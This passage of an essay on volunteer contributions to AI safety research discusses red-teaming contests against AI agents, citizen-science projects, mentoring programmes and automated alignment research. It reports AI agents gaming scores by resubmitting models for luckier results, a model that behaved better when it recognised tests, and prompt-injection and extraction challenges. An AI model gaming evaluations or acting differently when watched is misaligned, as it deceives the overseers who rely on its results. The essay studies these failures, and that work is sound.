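The judges make mistakes, and appeals correct only some of them. In the 2025 contest, contestants could ask a human expert to reconsider an attack that the AI judges had rejected, but nobody had a reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accepted one. The organisers later put the successful attacks through a stricter AI judge before choosing which to include in their benchmark.

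Some attacks succeed partly by luck, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the researchers could say only that at least half worked again. They considered it impractical to run every attack several times during a contest of this size. Repeating only the successes, about 3% of the attempts, would be much easier.

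The number of successes also overstates the number of weaknesses. The organisers removed exact copies but not attacks with slightly different wording. One contestant's 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 situations and on nine models, exploited a single weakness. A developer would probably learn more from that shared weakness than from 63 unrelated ones.

### Effort follows the score

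As in Foldit, contestants concentrate on what earns points. HackAPrompt multiplied a challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 10, by 10,000 minus the length of the prompt in tokens. It then doubled the result if the target was ChatGPT. A 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 therefore scored:

2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000

Schulhoff and colleagues expected people to attack GPT-3 most, since it was the default choice and had fewer defences. But people sent it only 55,854 prompts, compared with 276,506 for ChatGPT and 227,801 for FLAN, a smaller model with its own $2,000 prize. The researchers attributed this to the bonus and the prize, though some contestants said FLAN was easier to fool. Prompts got shorter as the deadline approached, probably because longer prompts earned fewer points.

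At DEF CON 31, the most popular of 21 challenges was to extract a hidden credit card number. It drew 2,350 conversations, compared with 275 for a challenge about false information on citizens' rights and 191 for one about inconsistent answers to questions about minority groups. Contestants may have preferred the credit card challenge because they could tell at once whether they had succeeded. If so, organisers who want to learn about less clear-cut harms will have to offer greater rewards for finding them.

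OpenAI's Kaggle contest rewarded failures that nobody had reported before. Weedon pointed out that this drew attention away from known problems, such as models working less well in some languages. A contest that rewards novelty also can't show whether a company has fixed the problems people found earlier.

### What success rates don't measure

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because contestants had advantages that real attackers rarely have. They could read the agent's whole conversation with the user and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off the extra filters that normally surround a model. But an agent may read thousands of web pages and emails a day, so even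 a low success rate could matter if many of them contained attacks.

Comparisons between models can be unfair as well. According to the organisers' summary of their report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations also don't identify the company, so nobody can use them to work out whose safeguards were better.

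A contest can show that a failure is possible and roughly how hard a determined person has to work to produce it. But researchers would need a random sample of ordinary conversations to learn how often it normally happens.

AI systems now compete with people at making AI models fail. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had built an automated attacker to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, and considered it too effective to release. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, which companies have used to test leading models. Gray Swan's 2025 contest banned automation, so its results don't show whether software would have found the same failures.

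### Whether contests make models safer

Gandalf, a game that the Swiss security company Lakera put online in 2023, is the clearest case of players' attempts changing a defence. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each level has stronger protection. Lakera has said that it uses these attempts to improve the filter it sells to businesses. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how much the filter improved.

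There is better evidence that data from the large contests reached people who could use it than that it made a model safer. Gray Swan (2025) wrote that the companies sponsoring its agent contest would get the full set of attacks and could use them to test their next models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plans to use the later contest's data to improve its own security tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

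Newer models seem harder to break. Dziemian and colleagues tried about 2,700 successful attacks from their 2025 contest on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind co-sponsored the contest, so the contest data may have helped make the newer model more robust, but Google could have achieved this in other ways.

### Who benefits

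One complaint about these contests is that they give rich companies cheap labour. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They asked whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They also objected that the public can test only systems that companies have already built and has no say in what to build.

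The sums support the complaint. The 2025 agent contest paid $171,800 for 62,000 successes, or about $2.77 each. If an attempt took one minute on average, the contestants worked for 30,000 hours at less than $6 an hour. Only 161 people won anything, and the top ten took nearly a third of the money. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for a single exceptional critical security flaw. Such a flaw is far rarer than a model that breaks one of its rules, so the two prices aren't directly comparable, but they show what companies can afford.

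In the contest rules, Gray Swan answered the suspicion that it was collecting free training data. It said that it would not train its own defences on the attacks, and that contestants were helping AI companies secure their models and helping the UK institute do its research. This confirms that the companies benefit. Contestants benefited too, since the ten with the most successes could skip ahead to job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute, and Gray Swan now offers training certificates and a route into paid testing. Singh and colleagues accepted that public events also teach people how AI systems fail.

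Low pay is the weaker part of the complaint, since people can see the prizes before they enter and many probably take part for fun. The stronger part is that contestants don't choose what counts as a failure and can't find out whether anyone fixed the ones they found. Weedon wanted OpenAI to publish which risks it had decided to deal with, why, and whether the findings had led to real changes.

How organisers handle reports will matter more as the number of reports grows. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a regulator that receives more reports than it can investigate. When the regulator took the most serious reports first, it dealt with more of the severe risks but tended to neglect problems reported by ordinary users, which could discourage them from reporting more. This result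 partly reflects the researchers' assumption that experts' reports would usually concern more serious harm. A contest organiser could reduce the risk of discouraging contestants by having reviewers spend some of their time on a random sample of reports, and by telling each contestant what happened to theirs.

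## Recruiting, training and keeping newcomers

Even when organisers treat volunteers well, most people contribute once and never return, and a few do most of the work. Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, measured this in seven projects that started on Zooniverse in 2010. In each project's first 180 days, on average:

- 27% of volunteers came back for a second day.
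- The 73% who didn't come back made 15% of the classifications.
- The most active 10% made 79% of the classifications.

Those 10% were slightly faster than other people, but not on their first day, so the difference probably came from practice. Activity tended to fall over time, with spikes after news coverage or emails from the organisers.

Totals of registered users are a poor measure of how many people are working. According to *Quantifying online citizen science*, only 20,748 of Zooniverse's 2.3 million accounts were active in June 2021. Foldit had 119,183 accounts and 465 active players.

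Open-source software has a similar pattern. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that 272 people, 7% of contributors, had made 80% of the changes to the programming language Rust. Most of the 272 were volunteers, but paid developers had nearly five times the odds of becoming long-term contributors. People who did more in their first month were also more likely to stay.

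Brief contributions can still be useful. *The story behind casual contributors* found that casual contributors were 49% of all contributors to the projects it studied but made under 2% of the contributions. In a sample of their contributions, 30% fixed bugs.

Drop-out matters most when newcomers need someone's time before they can help. Space Warps trained volunteers automatically, using images whose correct answers were already known, so a volunteer who left after five minutes had taken up almost none of the astronomers' time. Few AI safety projects can do this, so how they bring people in matters more.

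### Tasks labelled for beginners

Open-source projects keep public lists of issues, which are bugs and requests. Maintainers can label easy ones "good first issue". Newcomers claim these tasks, much as volunteers did in the Equational Theories Project, and can ask questions as they work.

*Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 48,402 of these issues. Newcomers had solved only 1,020 of the 3,875 issues whose solver could be traced. In about half of those 1,020 cases, the newcomer contributed again. An experienced developer took part in about 70% of all the issues, usually by writing two comments. Half of the first replies to newcomers came within eight and a half hours, but a tenth took more than 56 days.

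Tan and colleagues found that newcomers were more likely to solve an issue when an experienced developer took part. But those who succeeded with such help were less likely to contribute again than those who succeeded without it. Tan and colleagues thought the second group was probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with. That seems more likely than help driving people away, though their data can't rule out the latter.

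Newcomers who take on good first issues have become less likely to get their work accepted. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Throughout the period, about 27% of good first issues drew a pull request from someone new to the project. But maintainers merged 61.9% of these pull requests in the year to June 2023 and only 42.2% in the year to June 2025. Some were still open when the researchers collected the data, so the latest figure could rise to 52.8% at most.

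Maintainers also labelled fewer issues for beginners after January 2024. Those at Godot, the game engine with strict rules on AI, labelled none for 17 months and changed the project's guidelines in that period to reduce spam. The researchers suspected that low-quality AI contributions had discouraged maintainers, but they did not measure this.

*Do real safety work*, the contributors' page of an AI safety project for beginners, describes the same process, with a five-minute set-up. Many of the tasks need no specialised hardware or paid access to a model, but a maintainer still has to assign each task and review the result.

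### Mentored part-time programmes

Mentored programmes require much more effort from both mentors and newcomers. At AI Safety Camp, a project lead directs each team. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outside researcher's assessment, estimated the work at about a hundred hours. One earlier edition had 130 participants in 26 projects.

SPAR's applicants choose from a list of projects. If a mentor accepts them, they work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, then present their results at an online Demo Day. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student.

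Many more people apply than these mentors can take. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, announced in 2026 that the latest round had drawn 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in twelve. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

Theomachia Labs set out to take on some of the people such programmes reject. Its founders planned to be selective about research topics but much less selective about volunteers. At its launch, they said it most urgently needed advisers, help with screening and interviewing candidates, and money. Accepting more volunteers did not remove the shortage of experienced researchers, because they were still needed to choose the topics and supervise the work.

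The programmes produce research. Kairos credits SPAR with more than 50 publications and with supporting over 800 people. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025) reported in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted some SPAR projects.

It is harder to tell how many people the programmes bring into the field. Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time AI safety jobs after taking part in one of its programmes, and believes it deserves credit for a large share of them. AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, whose preliminary estimate was one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. Arb looked up the careers of 101 past participants and judged which would have succeeded without the camp.

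Neither figure comes from comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. People who apply to these programmes already want to work in AI safety, and some would enter the field on their own. SPAR now has enough applicants that it could measure its effect by choosing among borderline candidates by lottery and checking a year later what the accepted and rejected candidates were doing.

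### Weekend hackathons

Hackathons such as Apart Research's let people try research without a three-month commitment. Outside researchers can also use an event to attract people to their subject. Apart Research quotes Tyler Tracy of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who said Apart had handled all the logistics and he was still benefiting from the interest it generated. Another participant said Apart had helped him go from IT work with no AI experience to leading research at an AI safety company in under two years.

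Organisers choose their best stories, which don't show how many weekend entries become papers. Judging is also difficult because teams have only two days and little time to check their results. Judges need enough expertise to tell a promising experiment from a flawed one that is well written up.

There is some evidence that people who join a cause at an event keep contributing. *An Empirical Analysis of Community and Coding Patterns* (2026) compared ordinary open-source projects with ones that serve a social purpose. People who joined the social projects during events later made 0.09 changes a day, while newcomers to ordinary projects made 0.04. AI safety projects may have the same advantage, though the people who chose a social project may have been keener from the start.

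### What each route costs in mentors' time

We can compare the three routes with a rough budget that counts only the time of maintainers, mentors and judges, because that is what projects are short of.

**Good first issues.** Suppose a maintainer spends half an hour describing each of 100 tasks for beginners, and an hour on each pull request. At the rates that Hoshikawa and colleagues found, the tasks would attract about 34 pull requests from newcomers, and the maintainer would merge 14 of them. The maintainer would spend 84 hours in total, or 6 hours per merged pull request.

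**Mentored projects.** Suppose a mentor spends 5 hours a week on a project for 13 weeks, 65 hours in total, and one project in four leads to a publication. Each publication would then take 260 hours of mentoring. The one in four is a guess based on Kairos's totals of 800 people and about 50 publications. With about four people to a project, as in SPAR's autumn 2025 round, 800 people would make up 200 projects.

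**Hackathons.** The numbers in this example are all assumptions. Suppose experts spend 50 hours preparing a hackathon and judging 40 entries, then mentor two chosen teams for 65 hours each. If one of those teams produces a paper, that paper takes 180 hours of the experts' time.

| Route | Finished result | Expert hours per result |
|---|---|---|
| Good first issue | One merged change | 6 |
| Mentored project | One publication | 260 |
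| Hackathon, then mentoring | One paper | 180 |

The first row can't be compared directly with the others, because a merged change may be a single corrected line. It is more useful to compare it with the time an expert would need to do the same work alone. A maintainer could probably finish most beginners' tasks in an hour or two, so at 6 hours each, newcomers take more time than they save, and projects recover that time only if some of them stay.

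A mentored paper takes about 260 hours of the mentor's time, or six and a half working weeks. Many researchers would need longer than that to write a paper alone, so mentoring can be worth the time even if nobody stays. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the mentor gives 10 hours a week, the time doubles to 520 hours. If only one project in ten led to a publication, it would be 650 hours even at 5 hours a week, and the mentor might do better to work alone. Screening would add about two hours for each person accepted, since reading 6,000 applications at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

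The hackathon seems to take less of mentors' time per paper than the mentored programme only because half of its chosen teams succeed, compared with a quarter in the mentored programme. If its success rate were also a quarter, a paper would take two events and four mentored teams, or 360 hours. A hackathon therefore saves mentors' time only if a weekend's work predicts success much better than an application form does. That is plausible, and Apart could test it by recording what happens to the teams that continue.

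### Credit

Volunteers who give a few minutes may not care much about credit. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, a study of Zooniverse, notes that its contributors take part understanding that they will receive neither pay nor formal acknowledgement. Someone who works for months in the hope of a research career has more reason to want credit.

Some Polymath participants worried about the shared pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath. Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University who did not yet have a permanent post, joined Polymath8 knowing that the time might not count towards one. The project listed its participants online, but he didn't know whether his tenure committee would treat that as authorship. He was happy to give the pseudonym all the credit for the second phase, but he also considered himself a co-author and wanted to own his part of the work.

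Maynard had no permanent post either, and thought hiring committees might find it hard to judge his contribution. He accepted this risk because the second phase was so closely connected to his own earlier result, and he kept working on other things. Most junior mathematicians would not have had a famous result to protect them. Some of Harcos's colleagues advised against putting much effort into a paper under a pseudonym, but he found that the project brought him far more attention than his other work.

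These accounts come from the Polymath retrospective, so they leave out anyone who stayed away because of the pseudonym. Even the retrospective appeared under its contributors' real names and affiliations, because the journal asked for them.

Later projects have mostly named individual contributors. The Equational Theories Project's paper lists 34 authors, though more than 50 people contributed. The Busy Beaver Challenge let contributors use individual pseudonyms, so the contributor "mxdys" could build a reputation without revealing a real name. Galaxy Zoo was less consistent, since van Arkel became a co-author but the Green Peas volunteers received only thanks.

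The projects differ in too many other ways to show whether named authorship made people stay longer. But named authorship does remove the problem Nielsen described, as long as everyone knows the rule in advance. An AI safety project could state before it starts what earns authorship and keep a public record of who did what. Open-source projects already have such a record, because their version control software saves the author of every change.

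### Whether newcomers are still worth teaching

Andrew Lamb used to review newcomers' pull requests first, because DataFusion needed more programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he argues that AI tools have weakened both reasons. His time to review code is now scarce, rather than code itself, and people can learn faster from an AI tool than from an overworked maintainer. He doubts that anyone learns much when a contributor pastes Lamb's comments into such a tool and sends back its answer.

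Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, and pull requests that someone else has already approved. He also prefers contributors whose GitHub accounts are more than a year old and have some history. He admits that newcomers need his attention to build the record that would get it, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way around this.

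The best reply is that projects need future maintainers as well as code. Tan and colleagues found that a single expert did most of the work of helping newcomers in nearly 30% of the projects they sampled, and warned of the risk if that expert left. An AI tool can explain the code to a newcomer, but maintainers also need to learn whom they can trust with it. The xz attack shows the danger of leaving one tired maintainer to find help under pressure.

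Gaining successors may also take less time than the budget suggests. About 6% of the men and 5% of the women in the Rust study became long-term contributors, meaning they stayed for at least three years and were among the most productive fifth in at least three of those years. If 6% of people with a merged first change became long-term contributors, projects would spend about 100 hours of initial help on newcomers for each one they gained. That is very little time for gaining someone who can take over part of a project, though it would be a lot for a few small fixes.

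Lamb is probably right that maintainers can't give every newcomer a careful review. They could give first pull requests a brief reply and save detailed teaching for people who come back, since early activity is a fairly good sign of who will stay. Some people who needed help with their first task would still leave.

AI safety's mentored programmes last three months, which is long enough to write a paper, but shared tools need maintaining for years. The Alignment Research Dataset project was still looking for a maintainer in March 2026. SPAR and AI Safety Camp could reserve some places for people who want to learn to maintain an existing tool, with its current maintainer as their mentor.

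## What volunteers add once software can do the task

Andrew Lamb doubted the value of teaching newcomers because AI tools can now write the code that newcomers used to write. Other volunteer projects faced this problem earlier. The tasks that suit volunteers best are small, easy to check and repeated many times. These are also the easiest to automate, because every checked answer can be used to train a program.

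### Classifiers trained on Galaxy Zoo's votes

Galaxy Zoo's astronomers knew they would not have enough volunteers to classify the images from new telescopes. In *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) wrote that these telescopes would photograph more than a billion galaxies, and that classifying just 0.1% of the images would take over sixty years at the project's usual rate. They tested a faster system by replaying volunteers' votes on the first question in Galaxy Zoo 2, which asked whether a galaxy looked smooth.

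They began by combining the votes with the Space Warps method, which stops collecting votes on an image once its label is nearly certain. This settled 226,124 galaxies with 92 days' worth of votes, nearly five times the original rate. They then added a random forest, a program that pools the answers of many simple decision trees. It worked from measurements, such as how symmetrical a galaxy's light was. Each night of the replay went as follows:

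1. The galaxies that volunteers had settled became training examples.
2. The program trained on them, and the researchers measured its accuracy.
3. Once it was accurate enough, it labelled every remaining galaxy that it was confident about.
4. The other galaxies stayed in the queue for people or for a later version of the program.

The combined system of volunteers and software classified 210,803 galaxies in 32 days, at least eight times the original rate. Its labels matched the volunteers' majority votes 93.1% of the time, and some of the mismatches may have been the volunteers' mistakes. *Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the system made about 13 million of the more than 14 million volunteer labels in the original data unnecessary. However, these results come from a simulation that used only one simple question.

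Dickinson and colleagues thought it neither rational nor ethical to spend volunteers' time on images that a program could handle. They planned to let software choose the images that people see, a method called active learning. One way to choose is by the entropy of the program's answer:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability that the program assigns to one possible answer. If it gives two answers 50% each, H is 0.69, and if it gives them 99% and 1%, H is 0.06. People would see the images with high H. In simulations published in 2020, Mike Walmsley and colleagues found that active learning could cut the number of labelled galaxies a classifier needed by up to 35–60%, depending on the feature. The Cosmic Dawn project later used the method with live volunteers and a neural network called Zoobot.

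### Foldit after AlphaFold

In late 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 won CASP, the prediction contest in which Foldit players had struggled ten years earlier. It predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. After that, researchers had little reason to ask players to predict the shape of an ordinary natural protein.

In 2021 Foldit's developers added AlphaFold to the puzzles in which players design new proteins. A player can submit a design and see what shape AlphaFold predicts for its amino acids. If the predicted shape differs from the designed one, the protein will probably not fold as intended. Scientists had previously used Rosetta for this check, with poor results in one round. AlphaFold is a more independent check because it was trained on measured structures and does not use Rosetta's energy score.

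Players also took on work that needs more than a prediction from a sequence, such as repairing archived structures to fit X-ray data and designing drug-like molecules. Both tasks could eventually be automated, and so could protein design, since Baker's own laboratory published RFdiffusion, a program that generates new proteins, in 2023. Foldit has stayed useful because scientists who knew the limits of current software kept finding new tasks for players. Some of those tasks seem to be hard for players too, since Drugit has had only one confirmed success.

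### Mathematics with AI participants

Public language models were little help to the Equational Theories Project. On most of the hard questions, they suggested nothing useful that the participants had not already thought of. Bolan and colleagues describe one mathematical success, in which ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what one law implies. A small neural network guessed the answers surprisingly well. After training on 0.1% of them, it was right 92.2% of the time, and after training on 60%, it was right 99.7% of the time. That still meant about 66,000 errors across the 22 million questions, so its guesses could help people decide what to try first but could not replace proofs.

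Language models then improved quickly. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned on 21 November that someone had announced a Lean proof obtained via Anthropic's model Claude, which he planned to cover the following week.

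Some organisers of collaborative mathematics have responded by inviting AI systems to take part. *Polymath Plus AI*, a post that Hajaj and Kaminer (2026) wrote with the mathematician Gil Kalai for his blog on 3 April, announced a pilot in which AI agents comment on an open problem. Under the standard prompt, each agent writes three or four paragraphs, which might contain a new idea, a response to an earlier comment, a counterexample or a computer experiment. In a second stage, people would comment alongside agents that connect through a programming interface. Later stages, which would not take place on the blog, would use AI to help run and moderate the site. According to an update to the post, the first project began on 5 April.

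The prompt resembles Gowers's original request for short comments, but agents can write far more of them than people can read. Moderators may also have to deal with cranks who use AI. The first comment on *Polymath News and AI* (Kalai, 2026), which publicised the pilot on the Polymath blog, advertised a "Rust Engine" that had supposedly made the Riemann hypothesis obsolete.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a separate project with a similar name that would use AI to manage discussions, contribute ideas and check proofs. Its team includes Gowers and Jason Dyer, who was teaching at a high school when he took part in the first Polymath project. Both descriptions are plans, so they don't show whether people would still contribute much to the proofs.

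In September 2026 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

The Equational Theories Project offers a small example of the understanding that could be lost if software supplied the answers first. Its participants developed a sophisticated theory of one law, and later found finite counterexamples that answered the same questions without it. Bolan and colleagues wrote that they would not have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first. This is a good reason for people to keep doing mathematics, though it doesn't show that a crowd of volunteers would reach that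 understanding sooner than a few experts.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Some alignment research now also consists of improving a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and posted the result on a forum that all five shared.

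The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

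For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%.

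The contest was unequal because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Another comparison is more informative about what people can add. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. A volunteer who contributes an idea for raising the score on an existing test therefore probably adds little.

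The study first appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title adds the words "well-characterized", which matter because people had chosen the failures and validated the tests before the agents began. The agents also tended to follow the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

### Judging research proposals

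AI models are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

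The final test had 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The models scored between 41% and 60%, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

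The researchers found the task hard too. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies only to the clearest cases. They had an average of six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and one reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The study shows that models predict these researchers' preferences poorly, but it doesn't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

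### Which roles are left for volunteers

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, so the main bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. If he is right, the most valuable remaining work is what most volunteers are least prepared to do. In most of the successful projects described so far, experts chose the problems, as Tao did for the Equational Theories Project and the mentors did for CrowdMath. The low agreement in TASTE suggests that even experienced people struggle to judge which proposals matter.

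Volunteers can still inform those choices by reporting problems they know from their own lives, as the teenagers and other users who audited AI systems did. Such reports require no research training, but someone then has to turn them into tests. Chen and colleagues propose software that would build a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure. If it worked, a good report from a volunteer could give automated researchers a new problem to fix.

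The evidence for volunteers is strongest on unusual cases. Volunteers with no training in astronomy found Hanny's Voorwerp and the Green Peas, though they needed astronomers to follow up. Active learning could make such finds rarer, because a program may classify a galaxy's shape with high confidence and miss the strange object beside it. In the earlier example based on the Voorwerp, cutting the number of viewers from 12 to two would lower the chance that anyone asks about the object from 89% to 31%. If the program labels the image and no one sees it, the chance is zero. A project that automates most of its labelling should therefore keep showing people a random sample of the images that its software classifies with high confidence.

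Supervising AI agents usually takes more expertise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how much scores vary by chance. Volunteers might recognise the cases where an agent stated its plan openly, as when one called the process "just a lottery". There is some evidence that people can direct agents when they get quick feedback. When Park and colleagues asked people to make shopping chatbots fail, participants succeeded more than three times as often with AI agents' help. But people directing agents whose work they can't check have flooded open-source projects with AI-written pull requests.

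Independent scrutiny is different because its value depends on who does it. The automated research study was written mostly by people who work at Anthropic or are in its fellowship programme, and it used Claude as the researcher, the code reviewer and the detector of cheating. An outsider's check would be worth having even if Claude were better at the work. Anthropic has published the code. To repeat the search for one failure, running five agents for 48 hours would cost up to $960, and the 150 training runs would take about 75 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Repeating only the winning method would take about half an hour of training, and a volunteer with some machine-learning experience could then try the model on a new test.

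Outsiders can do this only where a company gives them access. In another part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is the most relevant to how companies may train future models, but volunteers can't repeat it because they don't have the early version.

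## Which alignment problems divide into tasks for volunteers

Access to a company's models is only one of the things that decide whether volunteers can work on a problem. The older projects suggest five tests:

- Independent parts: people can work on one part without following the others, as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did with each image.
- Small contributions: someone with a free evening can finish something useful.
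- Cheap checking: checking a contribution takes much less expert time than making it, as when Lean checks a proof.
- Partial progress: the work is worth something even if the project never finishes.
- Low needs: contributors can manage without years of training, expensive computers or private access to a company's models.

The first three are close to Benkler's conditions for peer production. The other two matter more in research, where a project may fail and much of the material is secret.

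| Kind of work | Independent parts | Small contributions | Cheap checking | Partial progress | Low needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating published results on open-weight models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Writing evaluation questions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Finding behavioural failures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling a model's internal features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
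| Building tools | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Collecting incident reports | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Theoretical problems | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Judging whether a system is safe to deploy | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Volunteers can repeat each published result separately and check their work against the original figures. One repeated result is useful even if nobody repeats the next. But repeating a result usually takes days, some programming skill and a rented graphics processor.

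Volunteers can write an evaluation question in minutes, and they need no special training for most everyday subjects. A set of 200 good questions is useful even if the organisers wanted 500. A reviewer can check the answer key quickly but needs longer to work out whether a question measures honesty or just general knowledge.

Volunteers can also look for model failures separately, often with only a chatbot. The red-teaming contests showed that software can reject most unsuccessful attempts, but a person still has to judge subtle failures. Incident reports, which describe something that has already happened, can also be written separately. Someone can write one in ten minutes, and each adds to the record, but the evidence needed to confirm it may be in a company's private logs.

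Labelling a feature takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone else's labels. Software can score each label, and websites can run the model for the volunteer. It's less clear that partial progress is useful, because a thousand correct labels may explain very little about what the model does.

Tools improve with every small fix, but the fixes have to work together, so contributors need to know how to program and maintainers have to review their changes.

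Volunteers can attempt a theoretical problem separately, but that doesn't divide the problem into smaller tasks. A counterexample may fit in a paragraph but can take weeks of reading to find. Experts have to judge the attempts, and it is often unclear whether a failed one brought anyone closer to an answer. Contributors need a lot of expertise, but no expensive computers or private access.

The decision to deploy a system can't be divided into small tasks because it depends on how the system's abilities, safeguards and likely users combine. Checking the decision takes much of the same evidence as making it. Although passing many tests can't prove that a system is safe, volunteers can still help by looking for failures, since one serious failure may be enough to stop a release.

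*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows the need for private access. Anthropic's tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. An outsider who could only send the model questions would have seen the 0% rate.

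### Repeating a published result

The J++ lens, a method for reading what a model represents partway through producing an answer, is a good candidate for replication. For example, a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has might represent "spider" before it answers "eight". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the method in *Circuits Updates*. Kola Ayonrinde developed it as an Anthropic fellow after leading the AI Safety Camp project on sparse autoencoders.

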